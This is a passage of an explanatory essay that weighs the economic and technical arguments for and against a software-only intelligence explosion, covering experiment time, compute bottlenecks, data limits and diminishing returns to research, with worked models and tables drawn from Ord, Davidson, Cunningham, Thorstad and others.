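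The argument from small steps can therefore survive in a narrower form. Incremental progress will be slow if improvements have to come in order and each depends on a long experiment, or if people have to judge whether each one is real. It will also be slow if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI increases the research effort. Prominent sceptics in late 2026 relied more on this last possibility than on the size of the steps. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarises Ramez Naam, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas as all arguing from diminishing returns and the rising cost of each further advance.

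## How far do training time, computing power and data limit the pace?

Suppose an AI company has to run 300 experiments one after another, because each result determines what to try next. If each experiment takes 12 hours, the series takes 150 days however fast the researcher thinks, which is far too long for a fast take-off.

A good researcher may need fewer than 300 experiments, and extra chips can sometimes shorten the wait. Suppose a team wants to find the largest step size at which a training run stays stable, and has 1,000 candidates. If it does one 12-hour run at a time, each result halves the range, so the team needs ten runs, or five days. If it does nine runs at once, spread evenly over the range, each round cuts the range to a tenth, so the team needs only three rounds, or 36 hours, but uses 27 runs instead of ten. With enough chips for 999 runs at once, it could finish in 12 hours.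 This works because the team knows all the candidates in advance, which isn't the case when people can think of the next idea only after seeing the last result.

Economists' growth models of AI research mostly leave out the time that experiments take. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out that in the usual model, software progress becomes infinite almost immediately if the number of AI researchers grows fast enough. They object that even infinitely many first-rate researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

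### How short can a generation be?

Ord worked out what waiting does to an intelligence explosion in general. His central quantity is the generation time, the time it takes to go once round the loop in which an AI system helps to produce a better one. Many models have no generation time, because they treat improvement as continuous. For example, capability *A* might grow at a rate equal to its own square, with time *t* in months:

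d*A*/d*t* = *A*²

If *A* starts at 1, it reaches 2 after half a month and 10 after nine tenths of a month, and it becomes infinite at the end of the first month. Now suppose that the same improvement arrives in one step at the end of each month:

*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + *A*ₙ²

Capability then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. It passes three million in five months but remains finite at every later date, because only a finite number of generations have finished by then and each has added a finite amount. The same holds if a generation takes a day or a second, as long as the time per generation can't fall below some minimum above zero.

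Capability can become infinite at a particular date only if generations shorten fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit in before that date. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers that run on the computers they improve. If they need two years to double the speed of computers, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Generations of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on don't shorten fast enough, because the first hundred would take a little over five years and the total would keep growing without limit. But if they lasted a year, a quarter of a year, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, infinitely many would fit into about 20 months. The gain from each generation could shrink over time, provided the gains still added up without limit.

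Ord doesn't know of anyone in the field who expects AI to become infinitely capable. A mathematical model that predicts infinite capability must stop matching reality at some earlier point, and he thinks a likely reason is that generations can't get shorter than some minimum time. If each generation still raised capability by the same percentage, growth would speed up while generations were getting shorter, settle into a fast but steady exponential, and eventually level off.

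This doesn't rule out a fast take-off, which needs only a very large gain within weeks. In the monthly example, capability grew three-million-fold in five generations, which would take five days if each generation took one day. Whether anything similar could happen depends on how long real generations take and how much each one adds. Ord also warns that AI research could become dangerously fast without any explosive growth. If automation made research only ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of progress every year. Four weeks would then bring 40 weeks of progress at the old pace, which is probably not enough to get from human-level to far superhuman AI.

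A cycle of improvement takes much longer in some parts of AI development than in others. According to Ord, an AI might redesign its own scaffold in seconds, while a better pretraining method takes months to yield a new model, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. He expects the fastest cycles to run out of improvements early, because each changes only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

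A company can use a more efficient training method to shorten a generation, to train a more capable model, or to do some of both. Suppose a run takes 90 days on all the company's chips, and researchers then make training ten times as efficient. The company could train an equally capable model in nine days, or train for 90 days and get a model that would previously have needed ten times as much computation. It could also train for 28 days and get a gain of about 3.1 times. Shorter runs let the company use later improvements sooner, but less of the current improvement goes into making the model more capable. Ord considers a series of such gains, each speeding up the training of the next model, and expects training time to reach a limit that further work can't lower.

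Researchers can avoid a long pretraining run by training an existing model further, and they can shorten experiments by using smaller models or stopping early when a run is going badly. Outsiders don't know how long these cycles take at the leading companies. Ord suggests that governments require companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with automatic checks.

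### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

Running many experiments at once takes chips, and a company that automates its research will have far more researchers long before it has far more chips. Economists describe how one input can replace another with a production function. A common one, applied to AI research, is

*R* = [*aK*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

*R* is the speed of research, *K* the computing power for experiments, and *L* the research labour, which can come from people or AI. The weight *a* reflects how much computing power matters relative to labour. The number *ρ* determines how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Economists often convert it into the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*).

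Let *K* and *L* both start at 1, with *a* = 0.5, so that *R* is also 1. Then hold computing power fixed and increase labour. If *ρ* is negative, the term *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and *R* approaches a ceiling of

0.5^(1/*ρ*) = 2^(−1/*ρ*)

Unlimited labour can at most double the speed of research if *ρ* = −1, but can make research up to 16 times as fast if *ρ* = −0.25.

| *ρ* | *σ* | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with 1,000,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
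|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.25 | 0.80 | 8.3 | 14.1 | 16 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17.6 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 31.6 | 1,000 | none |

At 16 times the present speed, four weeks would bring 64 weeks of research. With *ρ* = −0.1 and a million times the labour, four weeks would bring more than eight years of research. A fairly small change in *ρ* therefore makes the difference between a burst of progress and something that might be a fast take-off. The formula is symmetric in the two inputs when *a* = 0.5, so with *ρ* = −1, unlimited chips and today's staff could also at most double the pace.

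The debate about *ρ* mostly concerns a software-only intelligence explosion, driven by better software while the stock of chips stays fixed. One of the main defences of the idea is *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson of the research organisation Forethought. He begins with the evidence against the idea. Economists' estimates of *ρ* for labour and capital elsewhere in the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap AI research at somewhere between 2 and 100 times its present speed. An estimate for American manufacturing, about −0.4, would cap it at around 6 times.

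Davidson doubts that these estimates apply. They usually come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automation could multiply research labour by many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. AI researchers can also often learn from miniature models, whereas a washing-machine factory gains little from making a miniature washing machine.

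Estimates of *ρ* also tend to be closer to zero over longer periods. One explanation is that firms need time to reorganise around whatever has become plentiful. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise in days or weeks instead of years.

His best guess for AI research is a *ρ* between −0.2 and 0. He thinks the exact value matters little in the early stages, but with a thousand times the labour, research would be about 10 times as fast at −0.2 and 32 times as fast at 0. He sees a 10 to 40 percent chance that better software alone multiplies effective training computation by 100,000 in under a year. This estimate rests partly on his view, from conversations with AI researchers, that a ceiling below 10 on the speed-up from extra labour is implausible. That view is also a guess, because nobody has observed research with a thousand times the usual labour and the same chips.

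Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments, and that the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips doesn't. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. The number of those stays fixed, because a company that uses its efficiency gains to train better models needs equally large runs to test ideas for the next ones. Davidson puts more weight on the argument that there are several ways to improve AI without such large experiments, such as better scaffolds or lessons from small runs, and that only one of them has to work.

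### Two readings of the same spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity *σ* from the labour and computing power that AI companies had bought. They collected figures for OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year and includes its staff numbers, average pay, training computation and the rental price of its chips.

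If a company minimises its costs, the computing power it uses per employee, *K*/*H*, should respond to the wage *w* and the price of computation *p* as follows:

ln(*K*/*H*) = *σ* · ln(*w*/*p*) + constant

For example, if wages double relative to the price of computation, and the company responds by using four times as much computation per employee, then *σ* is 2. When *σ* is above 1, chips and researchers can largely replace each other, but when it is below 1, a shortage of either limits overall progress.

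In the first version of their analysis, Whitfill and Wu counted computing power directly and found *σ* = 2.58. If that is right, a shortage of chips need not stop a software-only explosion. In the second, they divided research computing power by the size of the largest training runs, which gives the number of experiments a company could run at that size, and found *σ* = −0.10. *σ* can't be negative in the formula, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

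The same spending can suggest either that chips can replace researchers or that they can't. Suppose, as an invented example, that the price of computation falls to a tenth over several years, the largest training run grows a hundredfold, wages stay the same, and a company spends a growing share of its research budget on chips. A unit of computation is then ten times cheaper, but an experiment at the largest size is ten times more expensive. If researchers need computation, whatever the size of the experiment, the company has bought much more of something that became cheap, which suggests that chips can replace people. If they need experiments at the largest size, the company has spent more on something that became expensive, presumably because it couldn't do without it.

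The data are too weak to choose between these readings. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power each company used for research. A news report had put OpenAI's 2024 spending on computation for research at a third of its spending on training, so they applied that ratio to every company and every year. In the second version, this in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first version has better data, but if it described research correctly, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result.

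Davidson has another reason to doubt that large experiments are essential. Over the past decade, training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so researchers can run fewer experiments at the largest size. If such experiments had been the main constraint, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is good evidence against the strictest form of the objection, though the growth of training runs may have produced some of that decade's progress.

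Even without a ceiling, fixed computing power can greatly weaken the effect of extra labour. Ho and Whitfill take the case *ρ* = 0 and estimate that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on computation. In a competitive market, that share equals the weight *a*, which gives

*R* = *K*^(2/3) · *L*^(1/3)

A thousand times as much labour then makes research only ten times as fast. By Ho and Whitfill's estimates, this penalty alone would make a software-only explosion fizzle out, although their figures are also rough.

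*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists three uses of computing power that could each slow progress: running experiments, running the AI researchers themselves, and training new models. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them among the three, so running more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for their experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the chips that run AI researchers, but acknowledges that a shortage of chips for experiments could slow progress.

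### Methods that pay off only in large runs

Some improvements hardly show in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run. The same seems to be true of mixture of experts, a newer design that divides a network into many parts and uses only a few of them to process any given word. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented figures in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, where the design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient in one of 10^25 FLOP. Actual estimates vary widely. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOP, though the benefit grew with scale in both.

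A gain of 10 percent is easy to miss, because researchers have had years to tune the old method, and a poorly tuned version of a better one may do worse in a small test. Small tests can also favour the wrong method. According to a paper cited in the *Notes*, filtering the training data helps small runs but hurts sufficiently large ones. Epoch AI didn't have the computing power to test a full mixture-of-experts model, so it had to leave one out of its experiments on which algorithms had contributed most to progress.

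Automated researchers might each have very little computing power for experiments. Suppose a company can use 10^26 FLOP a month for experiments and has a million AI researchers. Equal shares would give each researcher 10^20 FLOP, the scale at which mixture of experts brings a gain of only 10 percent in Davidson's example. The company could instead run ten experiments of 10^25 FLOP, but then almost all of its researchers would have no experiments of their own to run. They could still help choose and design the ten experiments, which would be very useful if they could predict from theory or a series of small runs which methods improve with scale.

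During a software-only explosion, training runs could not grow much, so methods that need larger runs would help little. Past progress, however, happened while runs were growing fast. Chan and colleagues note that this makes it hard to separate the contribution of better software from that of more computation. Using Gundlach and colleagues' results, the *Notes* estimate that if runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP from 2017 to 2025, training efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of that slower progress would still have come from the switch to the transformer.

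In September 2026, Davidson suggested in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that progress might be half as fast with a fixed amount of training computation, and that this "could very plausibly block" a software-only explosion. By late November he thought the effect was small.

What changed his mind was how AI companies probably measure their progress. Imagine that a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. It estimates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so it reports a gain of

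10^26 / (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3

To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the corrected gain is 2.5, and the estimated yearly rate of progress falls by about a quarter. The correction is modest because training runs grew only threefold between the two measurements. When researchers compare methods that are eight years apart, a method found early in the period has had much longer to benefit from the growth in training runs.

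These numbers are invented, and Davidson is guessing how companies measure their progress. He asks them to publish figures that would settle the matter. His correction also applies only to methods already found, so we can't use it to estimate how many more researchers could find if training runs stopped growing.

That number could be larger than past experience suggests. The *Notes* describe each scale of computation as opening up a new set of possible improvements. If an explosion began after companies had reached much larger training runs, there might be many useful methods to find that nobody could have noticed earlier, though the new set might also be smaller than the last.

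### Where would the data come from?

Dwarkesh Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that leading AI models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of words and parts of words, at least 50,000 times the roughly 200 million that a person takes in by adulthood. Larger networks need somewhat less data, but the formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla research implies that even an infinitely large one would still need about a tenth as much. Patel adds that companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill. If an AI needs this much help to learn how to prepare legal documents, it may not become superhuman at most things just by thinking in a data centre.

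Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, goes further in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), arguing that the necessary data often don't exist. There is plenty of text about how to negotiate a treaty or run a company, but hardly any complete record of someone doing it. Training on such text is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. In programming, by contrast, the text is the work itself, which helps explain why AI has advanced so quickly there.

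Reed doubts that AI could make up for missing data by generating it or practising in a simulation, because whoever builds the simulation has to know what success looks like. Even in programming, he says, project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Customers and voters are harder to simulate than programs, because nobody knows in advance how they will respond to a new product or candidate. An AI that improved itself only against its own tests might therefore get better at little besides those tests.

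Davidson answers, also in his September article, that an AI wouldn't need to practise every job in advance. It would first become very good at AI research, which happens inside the company, where researchers can watch its mistakes and create suitable training tasks. It could then design a learning method that needs far fewer examples. A learning method often works well in a new field, even though a network trained with it usually doesn't. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned both chess and Go with the same method, although a network trained on one game can't play the other.

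Reed objects that an AI shut in a data centre can't tell which learning method is best without a varied set of real problems. Davidson proposes that the AI develop a method on some digital tasks, such as mathematics, then test it on very different ones, such as video games and accounting software, and on a few tasks in the physical world. If a method does well on tasks that nobody had in mind when designing it, that is fairly strong evidence that it is general. This works better for tasks that a computer can score than for tasks like running a company, where success takes years to show.

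Reed also expects a lack of data to delay the automation of AI research. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the news site Transformer, he argues that much of what researchers and chip makers know exists only in their heads. Collecting it would take months, and companies would then need more time to learn how to train on it. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says in the same article that progress in this work depends on scarce human experts. One of the company's projects, for example, needs people skilled at attacking AI systems.

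Davidson accepts that a shortage of data would slow an explosion, for two main reasons. First, companies have so far improved their data by finding or buying the best that people can produce. To go beyond that level, an AI would have to make better examples itself, which takes computing power. Second, today's models learned how the transformer works from a vast number of tutorials, discussions and programs, but nothing comparable would exist for a method that an AI had just invented. The AI would have to write much of that material itself before its successors could use the method well.

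He expects both problems to lengthen each step by roughly the same proportion. If three steps would have taken eight, four and two weeks, they might take twelve, six and three, so progress would still accelerate. He would be surprised if the problems made an explosion last more than twice as long. The estimate assumes that the difficulties stay about equally severe from one step to the next. But they could get worse, because an AI that has already automated everything easy to check would have to improve at things that are hard to check.

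Even on Davidson's account, the last stage, learning the world's other jobs, would take longer than a fast take-off. He suggests that for each job, a thousand people could record their screens and wear cameras, producing about 300 years of experience in four months. Many companies would refuse to share such records, and he expects the automation of most work in competitive industries to take up to a year after the explosion. So an AI could become far superhuman at AI research well before it reached that level in medicine or management. A better learning method might let it draw conclusions from fewer patients in a drug trial, but a trial that measures two-year survival would still take two years.

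## Do diminishing returns stop the feedback from accelerating?

Imagine an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to halve the computing power it needs, so after two months the same chips can run two such researchers. Suppose the next halving takes three papers and the one after that takes four and a half. Two researchers write three papers in a month and a half, and four researchers write four and a half papers in just over a month. Progress speeds up, even though each halving takes more papers than the last. But if each halving takes three times as many papers as the last, from two to six to 18, progress slows, because the halvings take two months, then three, then four and a half.

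This example comes from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson. Returns diminish in both versions. The workforce doubles at every step, so progress speeds up if the work required per step less than doubles and slows down if it more than doubles.

### The threshold

A simple growth model makes this exact. Let *S* be the level of AI software and *R* the research effort that goes into improving it. In suitable units, the growth rate of software is

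(d*S*/d*t*) / *S* = *R*^*λ* · *S*^(−*β*)

The exponent *λ* measures how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers get in one another's way. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves. Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and measure software by how much research those chips can do. *R* then rises in proportion to *S*, so the growth rate is proportional to

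*S*^*λ* · *S*^(−*β*) = *S*^(*λ* − *β*)

This rises as software improves if *λ* is larger than *β*, or equivalently if the returns to research, *r* = *λ*/*β*, exceed 1. Diminishing returns mean only that *β* is above zero. They stop the acceleration only if *β* is at least as large as *λ*.

Each doubling of *S* takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the one before. The table shows the case where *β* is 1 and the first doubling takes a month.

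| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Months for ten doublings | Months until *S* is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 75 | never |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 30 | never |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 | never |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In Eth and Davidson's model, when *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, rather than 23 percent, because they set *λ* to 1, which makes *β* about 1.43. The ratio *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on both exponents.

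No real system would reach infinity, because, as Ord showed, each trip round the feedback loop would have to become almost instantaneous. The returns would also fall well before then, because there must be some best possible software for a given set of chips, and near that limit *r* drops to zero. Eth and Davidson see no reason why the limit should lie just above the first AI that can automate AI research. Humans are presumably the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent possible. That first AI would also probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses by adulthood, which leaves room for more efficient learning. If Eth and Davidson are right, *r* could stay above 1 for many doublings.

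Progress can also be very fast when *r* is below 1. With *r* = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software would improve 64-fold in under 11 months, although each doubling would take longer than the last. Eth and Davidson's version, in which the doublings slow down more sharply, gives about a 30-fold improvement in a bit under a year. They think the best AI systems now improve by very roughly this much in a year, counting the gains from using more chips.

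An *r* above 1 does not guarantee a fast take-off. Far superhuman AI might require a thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings. With *r* = 1.2, all ten would fit into four weeks only if the first took less than five days. Eth and Davidson put the doubling time of AI software at about six months in early 2025, and guess that it might fall to a month or two once AI has taken over the research. Starting at that speed, the ten doublings would take two months or more even with *r* = 2.

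*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar threshold with a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, which spreads if each case causes more than one new case. In the paper's simplest model, more productive researchers speed up progress but don't change whether improvements amplify themselves. The paper also finds that companies which share improvements can cross the threshold together even if none could do so alone. Suppose, for example, that each unit of progress at one of three similar companies later brings half a unit at the same company and 0.3 units at each of the other two. Each company's loop would fade out on its own, but across all three, each unit of progress would lead to 1.1 more. This resembles the fast acceleration across many developers that Hanson expected in his debate with Yudkowsky.

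### Estimating the returns

Nobody can observe *r* under these conditions yet, because AI does not do all the research and companies keep buying chips. But people have been improving software for decades, and their record allows an estimate. If software improves at a steady rate while research effort grows, the extra effort must exactly offset the extra difficulty, which gives

*r* = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

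If effort doubles every two years and software doubles every year, for example, *r* is 2.

Eth and Davidson took most of their estimates from Epoch AI, which used the number of researchers in a field to measure effort. For image recognition, where "software" meant how little computation it took to train a network to a given accuracy, the estimate was 1.4, with a 90 percent range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other kinds of software were:

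- computer chess: 0.8
- linear programming, a mathematical method for planning under constraints: 1.1
- how little data reinforcement learning needs: 1.6
- programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once: 3.5

For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson compared a median improvement of 28 percent a year with growth of about 7 percent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. This suggests an *r* of around 4, but they advise readers to be especially cautious about this estimate.

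They then adjusted these figures. The estimates leave out scaffolds and other improvements made after training, which might raise *r* by up to a factor of two. The estimates also count only reductions in the computing power needed for old abilities, and including new abilities might raise *r* by another factor of two. With both adjustments, their best guess was 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers in the past had more computing power every year, and in a software-only explosion they would not. All of these adjustments are judgement calls, and each is about as large as the gap between most of the estimates and the threshold.

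Counting only researchers probably makes *r* look too high, because it credits them with progress that came from their growing supply of chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues propose counting chips as part of research effort and weighting each input by its share of spending. They list published estimates that the number of staff at leading companies grows two- to threefold a year, the stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, and researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff numbers grow 2.5-fold a year and all other spending goes on chips, research effort grows about threefold a year.

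The same paper lists very different estimates of algorithmic progress, and the choice among them largely determines the answer:

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Resulting *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, the 2024 estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
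| All methods and data (Epoch AI) | 10 times | 2.1 |

The calculation is crude because it leaves out the chips that companies use to run AI researchers, for which no data exist, and uses the growth in all AI chips as a stand-in for the growth in chips for experiments. But better data on staff and spending would not settle the question while estimates of progress range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year.

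According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found in 2026 that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress had required more resources than the last. Using an economic model of recursive self-improvement, they concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

The rising effort needed to sustain progress is evidence against an explosion, but it doesn't rule one out. In the growth model, effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) for every doubling of software to keep progress at the same pace. With *r* = 2, each doubling would need about 1.4 times the effort of the last. Progress would still accelerate if AI did the research itself, because each doubling of software would double the effort available.

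### How strong is the loop now?

The simple model assumes that research effort doubles whenever software does. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption. In their version, better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort, but either effect may be weak. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or chips if

*r* · *a* · *b* > 1

Here *a* is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1 percent, and *b* is the percentage by which capability rises when software becomes 1 percent more efficient. In the simple model, *a* · *b* equals 1. If experiments on a fixed stock of chips made up two thirds of research effort, as in one of the cases in the last section, *a* · *b* would be one third, and *r* would have to exceed 3.

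Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index. They calculate that the feedback loop would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate, from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, that each point has added about 9 percent to productivity since coding agents appeared. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year, 9 percent per point would make research 3.6 times as productive after a year, compared with about 8 times at the 15 percent threshold.

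On these figures, the loop has about 60 percent of the strength it needs. A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. Let *k* be its strength, with the threshold at 1, and suppose that *k* stays constant while companies go on hiring people and buying chips. Software then eventually grows faster than it would without the loop by a factor of

1 / (1 − *k*)

With *k* = 0.6 this factor is 2.5, and with *k* = 0.9 it is 10. At 0.9 the acceleration would still end once companies stopped adding staff and chips, but until then AI would improve ten times as fast as it would without AI's help.

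The estimate is fragile because the 15 percent threshold depends on assumed values for the rest of the loop. If returns to research were twice as high as Cunningham and colleagues assume, and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would be about 7 percent and the loop would already be above it. They also say the benefit from each point has been increasing lately. In a METR note (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call their figures "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

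An acceleration might also begin and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model development than with others, which could produce a growth spurt. Suppose that training consists of two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one. Making that process a thousand times as efficient would make training as a whole slightly less than twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room to improve. A routine that already runs at half of a chip's peak speed can become at most twice as fast. AI may at first help most with changes that take few resources to check, such as faster routines for running a model, and less with new architectures, which take more.

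The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop is much further from the threshold and, on the best current data, would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. With the threshold at 1, its present strength would be between 0.1 and 0.2, and it would speed up progress by only about 11 to 25 percent. It would resemble the optimising compiler that makes itself 20 percent faster and can never gain more than 25 percent in total. Naam expects AI to improve itself without human help eventually, but he doubts that this would accelerate out of control without a major conceptual breakthrough. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing so too.

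A figure like Naam's depends heavily on the scale of measurement. He cites Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five extra points on its index roughly double the length of the tasks an AI can complete. Suppose a loop adds five points in its first round and then 80 percent as many in each round as in the last, so 5, 4, 3.2 and 2.6. On the index, this loop is below the threshold and fading. But an AI that started with one-hour tasks would progress to tasks of 2, 3.5, 5.4 and 7.7 hours, and the gains in hours would grow through the sixth round and then shrink. The same loop therefore seems to slow down from the start when measured in points, but to speed up at first when measured in hours.

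The growth model partly avoids this problem by defining the level of software as the amount of research that a fixed set of chips can do with it. This is the quantity that feeds back into research, and the threshold for acceleration refers to its growth rate. But nobody measures it directly. Test score indexes and task lengths are substitutes, so Naam's multiple and the 60 percent figure both depend on how well the chosen substitute tracks this quantity.

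An acceleration might also fail to spread beyond AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Progress in the narrow abilities could accelerate without a similar acceleration in the broad ones, for example if a lack of data held back AI in other kinds of work. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, Hanson similarly doubts that an AI with superhuman ability in mathematics and programming would quickly master most other jobs. He suspects that clever people mostly have better brain hardware, rather than a few general tricks for learning anything.

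The loop might be stronger if it included the whole economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* finds that automated research can offset diminishing returns in two ways: progress in one field of research helps others, and higher output pays for more research. If a company's software loop were slightly too weak to accelerate on its own, the company could use the revenue from its better models to buy more chips, which might make the combined loop strong enough. Building chips and data centres takes longer than improving software, though, so this route could produce an intelligence explosion but is unlikely to produce a fast take-off.

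### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, starts from the growth assumptions that the intelligence explosion depends on, rather than from AI data, and argues that nobody has properly supported them. Defenders of the idea usually expect machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Ordinary exponential growth would take too long. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would need 20 years to grow a thousandfold. Defenders therefore assume something faster. In a model of Bostrom's, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

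Growth can accelerate for a time and still end early. World population growth accelerated for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations instead projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that defenders have to show why the growth of machine intelligence would continue across many orders of magnitude, not only that it could begin.

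His main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The fish near the surface bite first, and those that remain are deeper and more cautious. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Chip capacity doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, as Moore's law predicts, but each unit of research effort contributed only an eighteenth as much to that growth in 2014 as in 1971.

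The chip example is less helpful to Thorstad than it looks. Capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years. To keep up the pace, research effort had to grow about eighteenfold, which is a little over four doublings. The returns to research were therefore about

*r* = 21.5 / 4.2 ≈ 5

This is far above 1. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates, of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, though they think these may be somewhat too high. So even though chips are a textbook case of ideas becoming harder to find, the returns were high enough to produce an explosion if better chips had increased research effort in proportion. They did not, because a chip that is twice as fast does not double the number of engineers who design chips. Automated research on AI software might remove that restriction, at least as far as the need to run experiments allows.

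Moore's law does support Thorstad's warning about extrapolation. He says many forecasters expect the law to end this decade, and most of the others think it already has. Returns that stayed high for forty years can still fall as a technology approaches physical limits.

It is also unclear why research has become less productive. Ritter (2026) explains in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* that Paul Romer's influential growth model implies that growth should be proportional to the number of researchers. But in the United States since the Second World War, research has expanded while productivity growth has fallen below its level in the 1950s and 1960s. Many economists think this is because new discoveries are getting harder to make. The White House science office seems to blame the agencies that fund research and the universities that carry it out. AI systems doing research would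 face the same increase in difficulty, but they might avoid many of the institutional problems, since a company could organise them however it liked.

A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, CITP, makes a case for even steeper diminishing returns. It suggests that designing machines may be like playing chess, where large increases in computing power bring only modest gains. If the speed of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, then

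d*I*/d*t* ∝ log *I*

A machine with a million units of intelligence would add new units only twice as fast as one with a thousand. Over a time *T*, intelligence would grow roughly in proportion to *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than linear growth. The post's author, who has studied computational complexity theory, finds this kind of diminishing returns very plausible for machine design but says we can't know for sure. This possibility casts doubt on Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it doesn't show that one won't happen.

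### Chollet and Yudkowsky

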